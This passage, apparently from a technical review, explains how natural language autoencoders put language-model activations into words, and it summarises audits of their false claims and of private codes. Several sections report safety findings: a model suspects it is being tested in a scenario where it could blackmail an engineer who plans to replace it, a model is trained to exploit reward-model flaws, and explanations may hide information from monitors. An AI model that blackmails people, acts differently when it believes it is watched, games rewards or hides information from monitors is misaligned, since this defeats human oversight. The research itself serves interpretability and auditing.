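False alarms were a bigger problem. Using the descriptions, Llama classified about 90% of inactive entries correctly, but the errors would switch on some 13,000 entries that should be off. Even with 99.9% accuracy on inactive entries, there would be about 131 false alarms for 50 correct entries. The descriptions also predicted strength poorly. When Llama was told which entries were active and rated their strength from 0 to 9, its ratings correlated with the true strengths at only 0.16 to 0.21. In preliminary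 tests, replacing the whole encoder with descriptions almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

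## Natural language autoencoders: how they are trained and what their authors found

EleutherAI's test suggests that a long list of separate descriptions is a poor substitute for an SAE's encoder. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes each activation in a passage of ordinary text instead of using such a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it in safety audits of the company's Claude models. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*.

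### From a vector to text and back

An NLA explains the activations of a fixed language model, the target. The verbaliser, which is the encoder, starts as a copy of the target. It receives a prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. Each token, a word or part of a word, enters a language model as a vector, so the program can replace the placeholder's vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages totalling fewer than 500 tokens.

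The reconstructor, or decoder, is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. Its input is the explanation, placed inside a second fixed prompt, and its output is its own activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this output is the state of a network that has just processed a description, not the state the NLA is meant to recover. A learned linear map with an offset converts the output into the reconstruction ĥ.

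The researchers scale every activation h to length 1 and minimise the average squared error over activations and the explanations z written for them:

L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50, an NLA with an error of 0.15 has an FVE of 0.70.

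Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) as a reconstruction problem. The link to mutual information is an inference from their squared-error loss, which corresponds to Barber and Agakov's bound on I(h;Z). For an NLA on Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71. The squared error fell by slightly more than half, so the bound rose by just over half a bit per coordinate after refitting the decoder's variance. Some of that rise may come from a better reconstructor rather than more informative text.

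### One training step

Each step of the main training has three parts:

1. The program draws a batch of activations that the target produced while reading text. The verbaliser writes a group of different explanations for each one.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each explanation. One step of gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error, as in ordinary regression.
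3. The same errors serve as scores for the verbaliser. One step of reinforcement learning makes explanations with low errors more likely and those with high errors less likely.

The last two parts run in parallel, and the verbaliser's update uses the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its choice of words, like L2X's choice of features, has no gradient. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. Chalnev tried a version of the trick for text but had not got it to work.

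For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each explanation against other explanations of the same activation. If four explanations lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely because its error is below average, the last becomes less likely, and the other two stay roughly as likely as before. The procedure doesn't compare explanations with the target's input text or with anything else that researchers know about the activation.

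In practice, the reward is minus the logarithm of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the logarithm because some of Gemma's activations were extreme outliers, a problem that scaling has since removed. Informal tests suggest that dropping the logarithm would slow training but give better writing at the same FVE.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss would be just as low if the text were gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this mainly by fine-tuning both networks on summaries first. Without that step, a copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, because it was not trained on such inputs.

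Claude Opus 4.5 writes the summaries from passages of text cut off at random points. It is prompted to give the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about" at the end of the passage. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the FVE grows roughly logarithmically with the number of steps.

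The summaries are short paragraphs with headings, and this style lasts through the rest of training. Claude has to guess their content because it sees the passage but not the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

The other safeguard is a penalty on drift, added to the verbaliser's objective:

β KL( verbaliser ‖ warm-started verbaliser )

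The penalty grows as the verbaliser's text departs from what its warm-started version would probably have written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that it keeps the explanations fluent. It has no term for truth, so it does not increase when the verbaliser makes a false statement that the warm-started version was likely to make.

An explanation could also score well by copying out the target's input without explaining anything. The explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the input, but they cannot reproduce all of it because the training passages are longer than the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that, when space is limited, describing the model's processing may help reconstruction more than quoting does, but they expect that enough optimisation could bring back either copying or gibberish.

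The method takes a lot of compute. The Gemma run took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and using an NLA to read a full transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Researchers can, however, reuse an NLA on close variants of its target model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that reconstruction on lightly fine-tuned versions became noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried.

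### Chalnev's version

Chalnev worked on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. The verbaliser follows the design of Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, language models that answer questions about activations in words. Its warm start used about 50,000 examples, which taught it to answer questions about an activation and to predict the surrounding tokens. Then came 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four descriptions per activation and a limit of 128 tokens each. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original activation and the rebuilt one. For vectors of length 1 this amounts to the same objective, because

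‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ)

The similarity reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a squared error of 0.4.

To check that the descriptions were specific, Chalnev generated one for each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt the vectors from them and looked for the nearest original. The nearest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the two networks work together, not that the descriptions are good. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites the result as the earliest evidence that the objective identifies activations without describing them. A wrong description can single out an activation as well as a correct one. For example, when a passage said that Alice gave apples to Bob, the description said that Sarah gave away marbles.

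Chalnev also measured what the descriptions leave out. GPT-5 read each description, with a note of which words the reconstructor weighted most, and answered a yes-or-no question about the original text. A linear probe answered the same question from the activation itself:

| Question | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in this biography a man or a woman? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
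| Is the article about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding multilingual text to the training data raised the last figure to 78.5%. The comparison favours the probes, which trained on each question separately, but it shows that the activation held information that the text did not convey. In another test, the target's input was an arithmetic problem such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, a probe recovered the first digit from the activation every time. The descriptions never gave the full answer in 50 attempts and included its first digit 52% of the time. They mostly contained numbers such as 5, 10, 12 or 15, regardless of the problem.

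A correct answer would also have been hard to interpret, because a verbaliser that can work out from the activation which sum the target was processing could solve it while writing the description, even if the target had not. Chalnev thinks the problem is more fundamental, because the reconstructor is a version of the target. Any text that puts the reconstructor in a similar state is rewarded, and a guess at the original passage does that well.

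### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed evidence other than the FVE that training improves the text. They set up five tasks in which they could anticipate what an activation should encode, such as user traits inferable from the conversation. A grader tried to recover the answer from the explanations. They ran the tasks on NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each reading a layer two thirds of the way through its target model. Scores improved during training on all of them.

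Some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability was already there after the warm start. The Opus NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tasks. The targets differ too much for a clean comparison, but the result suggests that NLAs shouldn't be ranked by reconstruction alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a language model with the full input would probably do well on every task, so the scores can be used to compare stages of training but don't show that an NLA is the best tool for these tasks.

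Results were less favourable in a related experiment, which tested verbaliser checkpoints as starting points for models that answer questions about activations. If reconstruction teaches a verbaliser to read activations, later checkpoints should work better. All the checkpoints beat a model with no such training, but more reinforcement learning did not consistently help, and the warm-started verbaliser sometimes did better than later checkpoints. A simpler method, which trains a model to reproduce the tokens just before an activation, often performed comparably and used less compute.

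### Hidden codes and false claims

The verbaliser and reconstructor might share a private code that depends on the exact wording of the explanations or the order of their passages. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on what the words mean.

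This excludes codes hidden in style or punctuation. It does not exclude a false dictionary of the kind described earlier, in which "bus" stands for a cat, because the French word for bus would serve just as well. Shortening the explanation to two or three sentences also lowered the FVE substantially, as did removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. This gap may have widened late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the losses to the information removed and do not count them as clear evidence of a code. Even so, the loss from removing contradictions suggests that self-contradictory explanations contain material that helps reconstruction.

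The verbaliser often makes false claims, such as invented quotations and names that do not appear in the target's input. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined. The researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge them. Its judgments were reliable but not perfect. Claims about the theme of a passage were more often right than claims about details. When the passage concerned Korean royal records, for example, an explanation might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage did not mention.

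The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the passage raised it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both differences held on average but were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. The second result may explain why errors persist, since naming a wrong but related source can still bring the reconstruction closer to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not observe further training replacing false claims with true ones, although this would be expected if true claims help more.

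Repetition was a more practical way to judge whether a claim was true. The researchers explained each of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore advise reading for recurring themes. All these results concern claims about the target's input, because nobody could check claims about its reasoning in the same way.

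### Steering with edited text

An NLA also makes it possible to edit an explanation and see whether the target's behaviour changes to match. The reconstructor converts the original and edited explanations into vectors, and the difference Δ between them gives a direction in which to push the activation:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The researchers tried this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, then steered at the line break only. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the commonest endings.

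The method worked about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might simply have made that word more likely everywhere.

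A second experiment avoids this objection. A system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations, changing only the "reward" for even numbers to a "penalty", and steered the model with the resulting direction at a single token of the system prompt. This raised the share of odd numbers more than steering with a random direction did. However, the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

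Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn a sentence into a direction that affects later layers. They are weaker evidence that the verbaliser described the original activation correctly, because a sentence written by a person might produce a similar direction.

### Replies in the wrong language

During testing, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case a distressed user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety tests, describes the autoencoder's explanations, though it calls the tool an activation oracle. The explanation at the word "next", well before "vodka", included "the text opens with Russian". This was false, since the text was entirely in English, but the explanation's Russian theme pointed to the cause.

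Several checks supported the theme. An SAE feature for Russia became active at the same word. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They also searched the explanations from five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations often mentioned the right language long before the switch, but almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

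The explanations led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples. This is the strongest check because the examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable, although five transcripts are a small sample.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may behave differently in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 has the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In a transcript where it declined and did not write that it suspected a test, an explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

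To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as suspecting a test if a grader flagged any of the 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. The model was counted as suspecting a test in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten it never wrote that it did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives rates of 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

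Requiring only one flag in 50 explanations makes the measure sensitive. If flags occurred independently, the grader would need to flag only about 0.6% of explanations to produce a rate of 26%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower figure than the model's own written statements did. This was partly because those statements fill only a small part of a long response, but even explanations of the tokens right beside them did not mention a test.

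Nobody can observe directly whether the model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved as expected under three changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Real use instead of evaluations | The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, both about designing evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from awareness | On all six evaluations, the measure rose with steering towards awareness and fell with steering away from it |
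| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | On all eleven evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, with several differences within the noise |

The steering check is partly circular, because the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one that the NLA reads. In the other two checks, an activation from a benchmark question may encode only that the text looks like a benchmark question, and the verbaliser could add the idea of a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the grader ignore explanations that only describe a task's format. They also argue that a verbaliser that is given one activation has less chance to draw new conclusions than a model that answers questions about the whole transcript, but they accept that it could still infer more than the activation contains.

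### An audit with a known answer

In the last test, the researchers already knew the answer. The test used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained in earlier work to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Documents about an invented Oxford study described these flaws, and the training led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew its habits exploited such flaws.

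Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA had never trained on the invented documents, but it started as a copy of the audited model, which had trained on them. In a typical success, the auditor prompted the model to show one of its habits, and the NLA's explanations described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

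The NLA did not help auditors find significantly more of the habits themselves. It also gave no advantage to auditors who could search only the pretraining data, because they found the invented study almost at once. The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA in this test read a layer just before the model's midpoint. Other NLAs, which read a layer two thirds of the way through, often mentioned individual habits but never the underlying motive.

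## Audits of natural language autoencoders: false claims that survive reconstruction

Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. This definition applies to the explanation as a whole, but people read explanations claim by claim, and Anthropic found that many of the claims are false. Independent researchers have since used the NLAs released for open models to study how many claims the reconstruction depends on, and whether it can help distinguish true claims from false ones.

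### Reversing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on ordinary web text. The audit had four steps:

1. The verbaliser explained an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the explanation.
2. A language model picked out the most salient specific claims in the explanation.
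3. A language model replaced one of these claims with an alternative and left the rest of the text alone.
4. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and Dingeto measured how much worse the result was.

The measure of quality is a rescaled cosine similarity:

score = ( cos(ĥ, h) − floor ) / ( 1 − floor )

The floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim is grounded if reversing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. Complete explanations scored 0.84, but very few of the 1,517 claims were grounded:

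| Drop in score required | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2% to 5.2% |
| More than 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5% to 2.9% |
| More than 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0% to 2.2% |

These figures depend on edits that change a single claim and nothing else. Dingeto compared two editing models. Gemma-4-12B, which made the edits for the figures above, produced valid edits 99.3% of the time. The other model did so only 68.4% of the time. Most of its invalid edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which inflated the apparent share of grounded claims about sevenfold.

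Changing the whole explanation shows more clearly what the reconstructor uses. A paraphrase kept 89% of the score and synonyms kept 83%, but masking every content word left only 4%. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the passage and not on its specific facts. Redundancy may also contribute, because if five phrases in an explanation all suggest a recipe, changing one of them will have little effect, even though the five together greatly affect the reconstruction. Similarly, either half of the earlier restaurant review was enough to predict the label.

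Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In one control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dingeto considers the gap between gist and detail more reliable. After correcting for chance, linear probes recovered about 18% of the gist from a single activation but only about 6% of the specific facts.

The verbaliser may be inventing details because the activation doesn't contain them, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Dingeto examined 316 false claims for which the true answer was a single token. When the target model's output layer was applied directly to the activation, the true answer was among the 50 most likely tokens in only 0.6% of cases. This rose to 10.1% at a later layer, so most of the true answers still couldn't be recovered by this method, and a faithful verbaliser would have to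 leave them out.

Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims did not help. Its score rose, but the separate audit still found that about 2% of claims were grounded. The reward counted clauses, and the verbaliser had learned to merge and repackage its sentences. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### Starting from false text

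Before reinforcement learning, the verbaliser learns to imitate summaries written by another language model. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft by Kevin Denamganaï, describes an experiment that changed only these summaries. Researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from ordinary summaries and another from implausible ones. A language model then judged the plausibility of the claims in their explanations, which here means whether they fit the passage and the facts, not how convincing they sound:

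| Starting summaries | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although the judge accepted fewer than one in a hundred of its claims. Training may favour true claims to some extent, since the second NLA's share of plausible claims rose slightly. But the ordinary NLA lost nearly two thirds of its plausible claims during the same kind of training. The method's developers had found a steady rate of false claims in their own NLAs, so the decline may depend on the model, the data or the judge. Denamganaï notes that the judge's validity is an open question.

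The experiment doesn't show how such inaccurate text allows such good reconstruction. A few true fragments might carry most of the information. Alternatively, the false claims might vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn, as in the earlier example where "bus" always stood for a cat.

### Telling activations apart and telling claims apart

Denamganaï explains results like these by comparing two referential games, which are versions of the signalling game that Treviso and Martins used. In each game, a speaker sees something and sends a message about it, and a listener has to act on the message.

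NLAs train on a generative game in which the reconstructor, as the listener, rebuilds the activation from a message. It has no candidates to choose between, so the message never has to rule out alternatives.

Somebody who uses an NLA to monitor a model is the listener in a discriminative game. They must decide which of several written accounts of an activation are true without seeing the activation itself. For example, they might have to choose between "the user is asking about trademarks" and its negation. The verbaliser isn't given the accounts the listener will compare, so it can't tailor its message to rule out the false ones. Several accounts can also be true at once, since a user who is asking about trademarks is also asking about law.

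Denamganaï predicted that NLAs would be good at telling activations apart but bad at telling true claims from false ones. Explanations of different activations usually differ in many words, and the reconstructor turns them into very different vectors. Two explanations that differ in one claim are nearly the same text, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will produce nearly the same vector from both. Training rewards the NLA for using the large differences but does little to make it respond to the small ones.

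Denamganaï tested this on 40 conversations, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A human trial on the necessary scale was impractical, so the reconstructor served as the listener. It turned each account c into a vector R(c), and the account with the higher value of

cos( R(c), h )

won the comparison. This favours the NLA, because a human monitor would neither see the activation h nor have trained with the verbaliser. The verbaliser's own explanation counted as the true account, and its rivals were of three kinds:

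| Rival account | Comparisons won by the true account |
|---|---|
| Explanation of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same explanation with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| Same explanation with one word swapped mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% |

The middle result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing two or four claims gave results between 56% and 64%. Fluent false claims were slightly easier to reject than mechanical word swaps, although Denamganaï had expected them to be harder. The reconstructor's output may therefore depend only weakly on whether the claims are true.

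Perfect identification also requires little information. In a related test, the listener matched an explanation to the right activation out of 40 in 95% of cases. Even a perfect score would take only log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, which the topic of the conversation could easily provide.

In one conversation, the rival account differed from the original only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The angle between the reconstruction from the original account and the true activation was about 22 degrees. Changing one claim increased this angle by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that preserved every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording true claims therefore increased the reconstruction error more than making one claim false.

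The test assumes that the original explanation is true, which is a serious weakness. Denamganaï counted a changed claim as false if its new content did not occur in the conversation, but did not check the claim it replaced. About three quarters of the claims in the explanations Dingeto sampled were false. If the user had asked about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" would both be wrong, and neither explanation should score better than the other. The 60.2% figure may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

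The rival claims also concerned only the content of the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it. Claims about a model's plans or intentions might be easier or harder to judge. Denamganaï suggests adding true and rival accounts to the training objective, to train the verbaliser to rule out false ones. Cosine similarity may also discard useful information. A trained probe on the reconstructor's output distinguished original explanations from superficially corrupted ones with an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for cosine similarity, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on the rival claims.

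### Identifying an activation and explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, makes a broader argument about what reconstruction can establish. Suppose an explanation contains the claims that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state, and the second characterises it by describing what it does.

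If the list of words is enough to locate the activation, deleting the second part will not change the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, may not change the score much either. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, it raises the score whenever it moves the reconstructed vector closer to the original, even if it is false.

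Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have disproved the claim that the model reached its answer through Texas, but a reconstruction test can't disprove a claim about what an internal state does in the same way.

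Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which may suggest that reconstruction rewards truth. Šekrst and Geld respond that proximity explains this equally well, because true claims are on average the most closely related to the passage. The deleted claims also concerned only the input text.

In the steering experiments, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation changed the poem. Šekrst and Geld accept that words about a model's plans can change the reconstruction. But the evidence about what the state does came from the model's response to steering. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description that produced the same vector.

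Their argument is strongest in what they present as a limiting case, where the characterising part adds nothing to the reconstruction. If an activation encodes a decision to soften bad news, mentioning that decision could well improve the score. Training might therefore favour some true descriptions of the model's reasoning, but one cannot tell from the score which ones are true.

The method's developers recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld agree, but object that such checks are least available where NLAs would be most useful, such as when a deployed model may have a hidden objective. They propose reporting the two parts of an explanation separately and labelling untested characterisations as hypotheses. They would also report the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate for uncheckable ones. That minimum is uncertain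 because the verbaliser may make errors at different rates when describing a text and when describing a model's reasoning.

### Restating the input or reading the activation

If training rewards only identification, a verbaliser could succeed by working out what the target model was reading and summarising it. Denamganaï cites two studies that support this objection. Li and colleagues found that existing tests of verbalisers can be solved from the text alone, and that verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the target model's. Anurin found that the released NLAs act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could use explanations from another model's verbaliser, though this lost the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Much of an explanation's value for reconstruction is therefore not specific to the model it describes.

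Models with a secret that does not appear in the text provide a better test. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. They made a separate copy of each model for "moon", "ship" and "snow", twelve in all. They then used the original models' NLAs, without retraining, to explain the fine-tuned models' activations. The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

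Some of those successes could have come from hints in the models' replies. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also examined the prompts used to request the secret word, which were identical for all three copies of a model and contained none of the secret words. The explanations still included a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbaliser that only restated the prompt could not have produced this difference between copies.

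Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 secret words for each of the same four original models. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to the verbaliser. This recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models before they had generated any text. The most informative positions were in the standard formatting and short system prompt that precede the user's prompt.

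The same researchers also gave verbalisers vectors that did not come from any text. They used about 30,000 word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and computed

h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

For activations taken at the words themselves, the explanations included the fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. Even for analogies where the activation for the third word alone never produced the fourth, the combined vector did so 77% to 82% of the time, which suggests that the verbaliser was not simply reaching "queen" by association with "woman".

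These results are strong evidence that verbalisers can read content from an activation that they could not get from the text. They are weaker evidence that verbalisers can explain a model's reasoning. Fine-tuning gave each model one secret word, and the researchers knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't know the word would see it in perhaps a fifth of the explanations, mixed in with many false claims. Also, naming a word identifies part of what an activation contains but does not explain how the model uses it.

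### When private codes appear

Dingeto looked for private codes in small models trained from scratch on made-up stories. Each story followed a template with five details: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation taken after the first three details but before the last two, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and later juggled and found a bead. The explanation had Mia at a market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. It scored 0.94 for reconstruction:

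| Claim | True? | Drop in score when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Painting | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the only true one. It depended most on "painting", although the painting had not yet happened at the point where the NLA read the activation. In the verbaliser's output, the word evidently encoded something else.

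This pattern appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs, three on these stories and two on stories about a marketplace. To check whether the false words were a convention between the two networks, Dingeto gave the explanations to a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbaliser's output. For the details that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not just worse at reading the explanations in general.

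Tests on larger models have mostly not found private codes:

| NLA | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic stories (Dingeto) | Independent reconstructor | False claims lost most of their grounding |
| Pythia-160M (Dingeto) | Comparison of grounding with truth | 48% of stated words grounded, 6% true |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Dingeto) | Paraphrase | 89% of the score remained |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Denamganaï) | Rewriting by another model | Median damage of 2.1% |

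In the last row, 100% damage would mean that rewriting an explanation changed the reconstruction as much as replacing it with an explanation of a different conversation. About 5% of the rewrites did more than 25% damage, and Denamganaï could not tell which ones by reading them. Shuffling the words caused 15.2% damage, which Denamganaï takes as a sign that any shared convention concerns word order, though ordinary English also loses meaning when shuffled.

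The results in these settings differ partly because the tests differ. A paraphrase, like the French translations in the developers' own test, keeps the meaning of an explanation. A paraphrase of the explanation above would still put Mia at a market, so the code would survive.

The reversal audit is better evidence that the Qwen NLA has no such code. In a code like the one in the stories, the reconstruction depends on false claims, and only about 2% of the Qwen NLA's specific claims were grounded at all. The audit could still miss a code spread thinly over many words. The Pythia result is more worrying because the network had learned from ordinary text, but we would need an independent reconstructor to show that its false words were a private code.

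The synthetic stories also gave the verbaliser a small, fixed set of words to use in a template. The released NLAs write freely, and a penalty keeps them close to ordinary prose. These differences may help explain why codes formed consistently in one setting, but no experiment here varies them one at a time.

### Training the target model instead

Dingeto's remedy changes the target model and leaves the NLA's training as it was. It is called RECAP, short for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". While the target model trains, small linear predictors read its activations at one layer and try to recover content chosen in advance, such as the place in a story. The target model and the predictors together minimise

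L = L_language + w L_predictors

where L_language is the usual loss for predicting text and w sets the weight of the second task. The predictors read the activation directly, so there is no text between them and the model in which a code could form. The correct answers come from outside the model. An earlier attempt, which trained activations to be closer to their own reconstructions, had instead erased content that probes could previously read.

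In the synthetic stories, new probes could decode all the chosen content in all five runs, and prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats. New NLAs trained on these models described that content correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. Their explanations still contained false claims about events later in the story, but the reconstruction no longer depended on those claims.

Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 common words as the chosen content. The predictors had to detect which of these words had occurred recently:

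| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a new probe for the chosen words | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Words stated by the verbaliser that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Words present that the verbaliser stated | 7% | 29% |

More than half of the words the verbaliser stated were still false, and many of these remained grounded. A new probe, set to find the same share of the words, was right about 80% of the time, so the activation held information the verbaliser did not convey. Changing the reconstructor and adding rewards for truth did not close the gap. Dingeto therefore recommends using a probe to check the verbaliser's claims. The probes also worked well on explanations deliberately edited to deceive, but only for claims about the chosen words.

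With 64 words, RECAP raised the prediction loss by 0.010 nats, a difference that could be due to chance. With 512 words, it raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which makes the correct next token roughly 13% to 18% less probable on average. One version with 512 words also failed, though its own loss showed no sign of this. Most of the words were absent from any given passage, so the predictors achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes could read nothing extra. Weighting present and absent words equally fixed this.

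When Dingeto continued training the model without the predictors, most of RECAP's improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Applying the extra loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP also cannot help with a model whose weights are already fixed. Most of Dingeto's experiments used a single random seed.

Even perfectly readable content may not influence a model's output. When Dingeto altered the activation that held the chosen content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

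## How faithfulness is tested

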